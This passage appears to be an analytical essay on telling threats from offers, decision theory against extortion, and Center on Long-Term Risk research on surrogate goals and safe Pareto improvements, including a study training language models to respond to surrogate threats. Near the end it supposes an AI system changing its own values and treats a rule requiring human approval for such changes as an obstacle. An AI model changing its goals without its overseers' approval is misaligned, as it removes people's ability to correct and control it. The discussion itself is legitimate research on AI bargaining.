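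A reader challenged Christiano with a less obvious case, a café where a customer who doesn't tip every day might get a latte made with a little less care. The barista is making an offer if extra care is extra work that she does only for tips, but she is making a threat if she goes out of her way to spoil the coffee so that people learn to tip.

Nesov suspected that "blackmail" might just be our word for situations where our minds have already decided not to cooperate. If so, anyone following the advice not to give in to blackmail has to recognize blackmail by an intuition that we don't understand. Christiano's test is an improvement because it specifies what to work out, although the advice then amounts to refusing whenever we benefit from being known to refuse.

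It also depends on a counterfactual question that may have no definite answer. Alice might think no deal is possible because Bob is stubborn, in which case she leaves him alone with his $10,000. She might also think so because Bob has no money, but then her button has nothing to destroy. Another reader of Nesov's post objected that an agent who can't respond to incentives isn't well-defined, since we haven't said what it responds to instead. Christiano granted that defining counterfactuals is subtle and that the distinction is a bit blurry. The blurriness is tolerable when P is a robber, but less so in the pay dispute, because the company would not exist if it thought no deal with its workers was possible.

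### Proposers who would do the harm anyway

By this test, Nozick's slave owner is making an offer, since he would beat a man who never bargained. That may be the right answer for the slave's practical purposes, because refusing won't prevent the beating. But as a reader of Nesov's post noticed, opponents would then have an incentive to make themselves sadistic so that their threats would look like offers. If Alice learned to enjoy pressing the button enough to outweigh the $500 it costs her, she would press it whether or not Bob was likely to pay, and her demand for $1,000 would become an offer to refrain.

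The same reader suggested a repair. Alice would not have made herself sadistic unless she had expected people to respond to incentives. So we should ask whether P formed his disposition in order to extract concessions and, if he did, treat his proposal as a threat. The repair also covers a firm that chooses a negotiator because he has no authority to change the terms. Stevens's second highwayman, who announces that he will kill the traveller and then asks for her money, also fails the test.

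Q usually can't tell whether P is naturally sadistic or made himself so, because both kinds of sadist behave alike. If she refuses both, the natural sadist harms her, and refusing him has deterred nobody. If she gives in to both, people can gain by becoming sadistic.

No one has to intend the result, either. In a further version of Armstrong's photographer case, no photographer looks for adulterous couples, but only those who happen to work where such couples meet can make a living, and the rest change jobs. None of the remaining photographers formed a disposition to extract money, yet they are there only because couples pay. It therefore seems better to ask whether the disposition exists because people give in than whether anyone meant to extract money. This question is closer to the spirit of Christiano's test, but Q would need to know the history of a whole trade to answer it.

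Christiano's post is about a case that is harder to detect, because P never announces a threat. P harms Q whenever Q fails to do what P wants, and waits for Q to learn. Suppose Q is a computer program that learns by trial and error and refuses one request in ten to see what happens. P asks for $100 ten times and punishes the one refusal, which costs P $500 and Q $150. Since $150 is more than $100, the program learns to pay. P collects $900 from the other nine requests and keeps $400 after his costs.

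P can even begin with rewards. He might pay the program $20 every time it sends him $10, then reduce the payment, and bring in punishments once sending money has become a habit. By then the offer has become a threat, but the benefit of complying has looked the same to the program throughout. If the program can't recognise a threat, a policy of refusing threats doesn't protect it.

### When the threatener commits first

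Suppose Q recognises the threat, and P has made it anyway. Bob now loses $10,000 by refusing and $1,000 by paying. Under functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, an agent chooses as if it were deciding what its decision procedure does everywhere, including in other people's predictions, and so refuses blackmail. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls the theory's recommendations in such cases "insane".

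The case for refusing rests on the threats it prevents, so it is stronger for someone choosing a policy in advance than for Bob at the moment when he must answer. If that person can bind himself to refusing, he doesn't need an unusual decision theory to justify it. But if Alice always does what she threatens, paying costs Bob $1,000 per threat and refusing costs him $10,000. A policy of refusing is therefore better only if it prevents more than nine in ten of the threats he would receive if he paid.

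A policy of refusing threats may not deter them, even if both parties can inspect each other's plans. Alice might give up because she sees that Bob will refuse, but Baumann thinks it is just as plausible that she verifiably commits herself to the threat and Bob, seeing this, pays. He finds no obvious solution even when both can predict each other perfectly. If only one can predict the other, the worse predictor may benefit, because the better predictor will see the other's commitment and have to adjust to it.

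Anthony DiGiovanni makes this objection in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), published on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group concerned with conflict between advanced AI systems. Bob doesn't let his policy depend on Alice's, because she could exploit him if he did. But Alice can reason in the same way. If many people give in to unconditional threats, she has a reason to make hers unconditional, without looking at what Bob has decided. Both may then commit at once, leaving her with $9,500 and him with nothing.

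Some people reply that a sufficiently sophisticated agent would be updateless, meaning it follows the policy it would have chosen before learning anything about its opponent, so it doesn't matter who commits first. DiGiovanni accepts that this may prevent careless commitments. But two updateless agents who ignore each other's demands are still playing Chicken, in which each does best by standing firm if the other gives way, and both do terribly if neither gives way. They might avoid disaster if they reasoned alike, but he sees no strong reason to expect this. His argument seems logically right to me, but it leaves open how often such collisions would happen, and DiGiovanni expects that smart agents will mostly avoid catastrophic conflict.

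Armstrong notes that the number of other people watching affects the odds. Suppose an extorter has twenty targets, one of whom is known never to give in. He would leave her alone if there were nobody else, but punishing her shows the other nineteen that he is serious. With Alice's numbers, he spends $500 punishing her and collects $19,000 from the others, so he may hope that somebody resists. The incentives reverse when many extorters face one target, such as a government that refuses to negotiate with terrorists, because the target has a reputation to protect and the extorters have no other victims to impress.

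By contrast, a trader who blows up an ordinary deal to get better terms will get fewer and worse offers from the other nineteen, which gives him a reason not to do it. Armstrong's argument therefore gives Q more reason to hold out in trade than against a protection racket. This is awkward for anyone who hoped to refuse threats and accept offers.

Baumann considers laws that punish people who fail to help in an emergency. If a pure egoist would not otherwise have helped, the state is technically extorting help from him. He might gain by being known to ignore the law, but because the law applies to many people, the state has good reason to punish him so that others obey. Most people gain from living under such laws, and Baumann thinks this is why they regard them as legitimate. Someone who classifies proposals only by their effect on herself will overlook this general benefit.

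### Unfair splits and partial refusal

Suppose P offers Q $1 out of $10 and will keep the rest, but neither gets anything if she refuses. Q would have got nothing if P had thought that no deal was possible, so by that baseline his proposal is an offer, and she would take it under a policy of accepting offers. But if she is known to accept $1, she will never get more. She does better if people know that she will reject $1 and accept $5. The two versions of Christiano's test therefore give different results for lopsided bargains, because the proposal leaves Q better off than no deal, but she still gains by being known to refuse it.

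P has a complaint too, because when Q announces that she will reject anything below $5, she is proposing to hurt them both unless he complies. If he had been unable to respond to her announcement, she would have taken the $1. The reasoning for why Bob should ignore Alice also implies that P should ignore Q's announcement and offer $1 anyway. Each can call the other the threatener, and who is right depends on whether the baseline is an even split or nothing.

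Mikhail Samin has defended a rule, adapted from one of Yudkowsky's, that reduces the losses from this disagreement. Q should accept an unfair proposal with a probability just low enough that P gains nothing by making it. Suppose a fair share is $5. If P offers $4 and keeps $6, Q accepts slightly less often than five times in six, so P gets slightly less than $5 on average. If P offers $1 and keeps $9, Q accepts slightly less often than five times in nine.

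Samin applies the same rule to threats, using Chicken as the example. If neither player swerves, both lose 100. If one swerves, she loses 1 and the other gains 5, and if both swerve they get 0. Samin takes 2 to be the fair payoff, since the players could toss a coin for who swerves, and the average of 5 and −1 is 2. Now P commits himself never to swerve. Q gives in 97% of the time, which brings him

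0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85,

a little less than he would have got by cooperating. Q loses about 4 on average, whereas she would lose 100 by always standing firm.

In general, suppose P gains *G* if Q gives in, loses *L* if he has to carry out the threat, and would get *f* from a fair arrangement. Then Q must give in with a probability below (*f* + *L*)/(*G* + *L*). Q loses little by following this rule in Chicken, because a collision is so bad for P that Q can still give in often. Bob does much worse under it. Alice gains $1,000, loses $500, and is entitled to nothing, so he must pay less than one time in three. If she has committed to her threat regardless of his policy, he loses about $7,000 on average, which is not much better than refusing outright.

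Q also has to know P's payoffs to work out the probability, and Samin advises her to refuse if she knows nothing about them. The commitment problem also remains. DiGiovanni argues that a policy of demanding a fair share and rejecting unfair offers in proportion to how unfair they are works only if nearly everyone adopts it, or if the other side adjusts its own policy in response.

The "fair payoff" is also a reference point, and people can disagree about it as they do about defaults. If P and Q each believe they deserve $6 of the $10, P will offer $4 and Q will accept slightly less than two times in three. They will lose more than a third of their deals even though neither is trying to cheat. If Alice persuades Bob that he owes her $800 for an old favour, *f* rises from 0 to 800 and he should pay nearly 87% of the time.

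## Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements at the Center on Long-Term Risk

Refusing only some threats still leaves Bob exposed if Alice has already committed to carrying out her threats, because she will do so whenever he refuses. CLR worries about this happening between advanced AI systems. According to Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda*, its primary concern is conflict in which such systems deliberately create suffering. A system that acts on human preferences would be vulnerable, since another system could threaten to do whatever violates those preferences most, such as killing people.

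A surrogate goal is supposed to make such threats harmless when someone carries them out. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work there in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post.

In Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Bob expects Alice to threaten to kill him unless he gives her money. He changes his own values so that he cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm in diameter. Alice can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Bob may well pay, but if he refuses and Alice makes the sphere, he is still alive.

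Ideally, Bob responds to threats just as he did before the change, and Alice gets her money just as often. People can't easily rewrite their values like this, so the proposal is mainly for AI systems, whose designers could build in a surrogate goal from the start.

### Clifton's two games

Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, models the idea with two payoff tables, combined below. Bob sends an AI agent to deal with Alice. In the first game she can threaten only his true goal, while in the second she can also threaten the surrogate. Bob's payoff is listed first.

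| | Alice threatens the true goal | Alice threatens the surrogate | Alice makes no threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent gives in | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Agent refuses | −10, −2 | 0, −1.9 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the agent refuses 20% of threats. If Alice threatens the true goal, Bob gets 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × (−10) = −6 on average. If she threatens the surrogate, he gets 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 0 = −4, a loss that comes entirely from giving in. Alice's average rises from 3.60 to 3.62, because she loses 1.9 instead of 2 when she carries out a threat against the surrogate. So she has a small reason to choose the surrogate, and both of them gain.

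The discount also makes threats slightly more tempting. A threat against the surrogate is worth making if the agent gives in more than 27.5% of the time, compared with 28.6% for a threat against the true goal.

Bob loses nothing when Alice carries out a threat against the surrogate, so if he answered her himself, he would always refuse. Alice would foresee this and threaten his true goal instead. The agent therefore has to care about threats against the surrogate. In Clifton's second table, the agent loses 10 when it refuses either kind of threat, even though Bob loses 10 only when the threat is against his true goal.

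### Which designs have to recognise a threat

A permanent surrogate goal doesn't require a baseline. The agent dislikes platinum spheres of that size no matter who makes them or why, so it never has to decide whether Alice is making a threat, an offer or a warning. If Bob's original policy was to refuse threats and accept offers, he still needs a baseline for that policy.

The drawback is that the agent will also act on its new goal when nobody is threatening it. If a museum commissions a platinum sphere of that exact size, the agent will pay to stop the project, even though Bob doesn't care about the sphere. Baumann chose such an odd object to make this unlikely. He considers it more elegant to make the goal "dormant", so that the agent objects to spheres only if they result from a threat. But then the agent has to tell threats from mutually beneficial trade, which Baumann calls "quite difficult".

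He also suggests an ambitious variant in which the surrogate goal is to prevent something Bob would love, so that carrying out the threat would benefit Bob. This goal practically has to be dormant, since otherwise the agent would try to prevent what Bob most wants.

Still, a dormant surrogate goal is less demanding than a threat-ignoring policy. Alice gains by disguising her threat as an offer or a warning if the agent ignores threats, but if it has a dormant surrogate goal, she wants it to recognise the threat, because otherwise it won't care about the sphere and won't pay. Mistakes also do less harm. If the agent doesn't recognise threats against the surrogate, Alice will go back to threatening Bob's true goal, which leaves him where he was before he adopted the surrogate.

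In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches on language models. They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens the user, for example by saying "suspend your campaign or I'll spend $100 on negative ads about your business". In a matching version, the threatener says he will burn $100 of his own money. They wanted the model to give in to the second threat exactly as often as it normally gives in to the first.

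Simply telling the model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Two other methods worked much better:

- In fine-tuning, the researchers trained the model on its normal answers to ordinary threats, paired with the money-burning versions.
- In the three-step method, the model first decides whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat. If so, it translates the threat into the ordinary one, and then answers the translation in a fresh context where nothing mentions surrogate goals.

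Fine-tuning matched the normal responses slightly better, but the three-step method had fewer side effects. The researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats. In these scenarios, the fine-tuned models changed their behaviour by about 9 percentage points, and the three-step models by 1 to 5, depending on the model. These results illustrate the trade-off between permanent and dormant goals, and suggest that the detector was worth including.

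The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are far behind current ones, so the ranking of the methods matters more than the error rates. The detector's task was also much easier than classifying Nozick's cases, such as the supplier who has changed his terms. It had to distinguish a threat to burn money from, say, a bush fire approaching a house full of cash. The researchers did include a baseline when they defined a threat as a harmful action that the threatener would "otherwise not be interested in". They cite the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on coercion, but they could write their scenarios without choosing among the baselines it discusses.

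### Making the deflection work

Most of the other obstacles would remain even if everyone agreed on a baseline. One is credibility, because if Alice doubts that Bob cares about the sphere, she will threaten his life instead. People usually learn what others value by watching what they do, and Bob visibly avoids death every day. But Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that Bob would hardly ever act on a good surrogate goal, so his behaviour provides no evidence of it. He could waste some money on preventing spheres to prove he is serious, or designers could make an AI system's goals open to inspection. Timing matters too, because once Bob really hates the sphere, he has a reason to keep that secret.

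Baumann also wants the change to be "threatener-neutral", making threats against Bob neither more nor less attractive. If the sphere is too easy to make, or threatening to make it is too safe because death threats are illegal and sphere threats aren't, Bob will receive more threats. If the change makes extortion less profitable, threateners may punish Bob by attacking his original goals, to discourage others from doing the same. Committing never to give in carries this risk, though Baumann thinks it might still be worthwhile. He suggests adopting the surrogate goal first, so that it deflects any punishment for later, more hostile measures.

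Neutrality is hard to achieve because costs can change, for example if platinum gets cheaper, and because Alice knows her own costs better than Bob does. Suppose Bob thinks that attacking his true goal would cost her 2, so he picks a surrogate that costs her 1.9 to attack. If attacking the true goal actually costs her 1.5, she will still attack it. He can pick a surrogate that costs her even less to attack, but that weakens his bargaining position. *Surrogate goals and private information* estimates this loss with the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the payment that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over conflict.

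The model in *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) implies that Bob pays *α*(*T* − *C*)/2, where *T* and *C* are the costs to Bob and Alice if she carries out the threat, and *α*, between 0 and 1, measures how credible the threat is. With Clifton's figures of *T* = 10 and *C* = 2 and a fully credible threat, Bob pays 4. If he picks a surrogate that costs Alice only 1 to attack, he pays 4.5.

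Clifton adds that the reasoning may repeat. Once the agent cares about spheres, it has the same reason to protect them with a second surrogate goal, and then a third. Alice must lose slightly less by carrying out a threat against each new goal than against the last. If her loss shrinks by 0.1 at every step, it reaches zero after twenty steps, and she will threaten Bob if there is any chance that he will pay. Baumann answers that the agent should commit to not changing its goals again, although he isn't sure how to implement that commitment.

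With many agents, the surrogate goals also have to be compatible. A threat to kill Bob puts pressure on his whole family, but a threat to make his sphere puts pressure only on him, so Alice may prefer the death threat. His relatives could all adopt the same surrogate goal, but then they might receive threats that used to affect only Bob. Baumann would like people with similar goals to have similar surrogates, but sees no clear way for them to coordinate this.

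### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) generalize the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. Several players each send a representative to play a game for them. By default, they tell the representatives to play as well as they can. Oesterheld and Conitzer ask whether the players can jointly change these instructions so that everyone ends up at least as well off, however the representatives would have played. Such a change is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI).

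Clifton gives the example of a simulated war. Two countries dispute a territory, which we can suppose is worth 100 to each. The first has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side loses 20 by fighting. War is then worth 60 − 20 = 40 to the first country and 40 − 20 = 20 to the second. If they let a trusted simulator decide who wins instead, the expected values are 60 and 40.

But suppose war does 50 in damage to each side. The second country would expect a net loss of 10 from fighting, so it would surrender if the first was sure to fight, and the first would get all 100. A simulated war does no damage, so the second country would rather fight, and the first country's expected gain falls to 60. The simulation is safe only if both countries bargain as if war would still do this damage, and use the simulator only where they would really have fought. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research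 Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) includes this condition in its description of simulated conflict.

He argues that SPIs are unusually robust because the parties don't have to agree on a fair deal, whereas Samin's rule needs a fair payoff before anyone can apply it. In an example from Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026), two players face a game of Chicken with the payoffs in the middle column. They agree to play a symbolic version first, then take whatever real actions and make whatever payments produce the payoffs in the right column.

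| Outcome | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

(The extra value comes from an action in the original game that the second player would never normally choose, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0.)

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. The gain from daring against someone who swerves falls from 2 to 1, and the loss from daring against someone who dares falls from 10 to 5. Because both have halved, neither player has a new reason to be bolder. Players who each expect the other to swerve could never agree on a fair compromise, but both can accept this change. The argument assumes that people play two games with the same structure in the same way. This is plausible for careful maximisers of expected payoff, but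 less so for people who find −2 less frightening than −9.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested their methods on randomly generated games. When the players could pay each other, SPIs were larger and substantially more common than under earlier methods.

Disagreement can return when several SPIs are available and each player insists on the one that suits her best. DiGiovanni and two colleagues address this in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, where the players submit computer programs that can read one another's code. Each program makes its usual demand, but if the demands clash, it can renegotiate. Suppose one AI system demands half of some resource and another demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, they still make those demands but fall back on a less destructive conflict.

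Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player prefers to be willing to renegotiate at least down to the lowest payoff she could get in any efficient outcome. This guarantees everyone at least that payoff, even without agreement on a particular improvement. The guarantee is modest, roughly what a player would get by conceding everything, but far better than the doomsday device. The paper also proves that renegotiation guarantees no higher payoff.

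### Better than what the agents would otherwise have done

An SPI makes everyone better off than under their original strategies, so we have to know what those strategies are. Oesterheld has pointed out that even if an SPI improves on the default way of playing, the agents might do better with a strategy that is neither the default nor the SPI. The Center on Long-Term Risk discusses this gap in its agenda.

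In Clifton's game, the surrogate goal raises Bob's payoff from −6 to −4 if his agent would otherwise have refused 20% of threats. But if Alice believed that the agent would refuse every threat, she wouldn't make any and Bob would get 0. Refusing every threat isn't an SPI, because Alice would lose her 3.60, but Bob may see no reason to care about that. He has a reason to prefer the surrogate goal only if he doubts that he can convince Alice in time, or fears that she will punish him for trying.

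This has the same structure as Nozick's problem, although CLR's researchers reached it through game theory. We can't call a change in bargaining an improvement without saying how the agents would have bargained otherwise, just as we can't call a proposal a threat without saying what P would have done otherwise. CLR's version avoids the disputes about rights, because nobody needs to settle what P owes Q. DiGiovanni and his colleagues try to avoid choosing a default by looking for changes that improve on *any* strategies the agents might have started with.

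Even then, the agents may choose different strategies because they know an SPI is coming. Suppose Bob realises that he loses nothing by refusing surrogate threats, and builds an agent that refuses 60% of all threats. If Alice threatens the surrogate, he loses only 2 on average, but her payoff falls to 0.86. She would have been better off if nobody had thought of surrogate goals, so she has good reason not to cooperate with Bob's.

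DiGiovanni's agenda contains two conditions that might reassure her:

- *Participation independence* requires an agent to make the same demands as it would have made if the other side had not taken part in the SPI.
- *Foreknowledge independence* requires an agent to make the same demands as it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side would not take part.

Bob's tougher agent satisfies participation independence, because it refuses 60% of threats whichever goal Alice attacks. But if Bob had known that Alice would attack only his true goal, he would have kept the refusal rate at 20%, so he violates foreknowledge independence. The violation can also hurt him. If Alice ignores the surrogate after all, refusing 60% of threats leaves him with −8 on average, instead of the −6 he would have had without the surrogate and the tougher agent.

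DiGiovanni is not sure that foreknowledge independence is necessary. If it is, Bob should adopt the surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that already has the goal will set its refusal rate carefully, because it minds losing the surrogate as much as Bob minds losing what he values. Bob has no such stake in the surrogate until he adopts the goal. Alice has to verify what Bob would have done if he had expected her to act differently, which is at least as hard as finding out what a robber would have done if he had expected no money.

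### Testing current models

CLR expects that advanced AI systems will probably use SPIs by default, but worries that earlier systems or their developers could accidentally rule them out. For example, a developer might, as a precaution, forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve such a change, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal.

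The agenda, published in April 2026, therefore includes plans to evaluate current models. Researchers would check whether a model recommends irreversible commitments that rule out SPIs, including when a user asks for them, and whether it suggests an SPI where one would clearly help. They would also check whether it can tell what is and isn't an SPI, and whether it makes obvious mistakes about other parties' incentives. The tests would start with simple conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents.

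DiGiovanni reported in the agenda, on what he called anecdotal evidence, that models were mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even with a lot of background material. His follow-up guide, *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (2026), is a plan for measuring how models behave rather than a set of measurements. It builds on some first attempts and sets out a workflow, next steps and a rough standard for what counts as a clear failure. DiGiovanni expects clear failures to be rare and is unsure how much we can learn about later models from current ones.

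The evaluations cover only unambiguous mistakes, such as misdescribing an SPI, partly because broader attempts to change how models bargain could backfire. A model presumably wouldn't fail for rejecting foreknowledge independence, since the researchers haven't decided whether agents need it.
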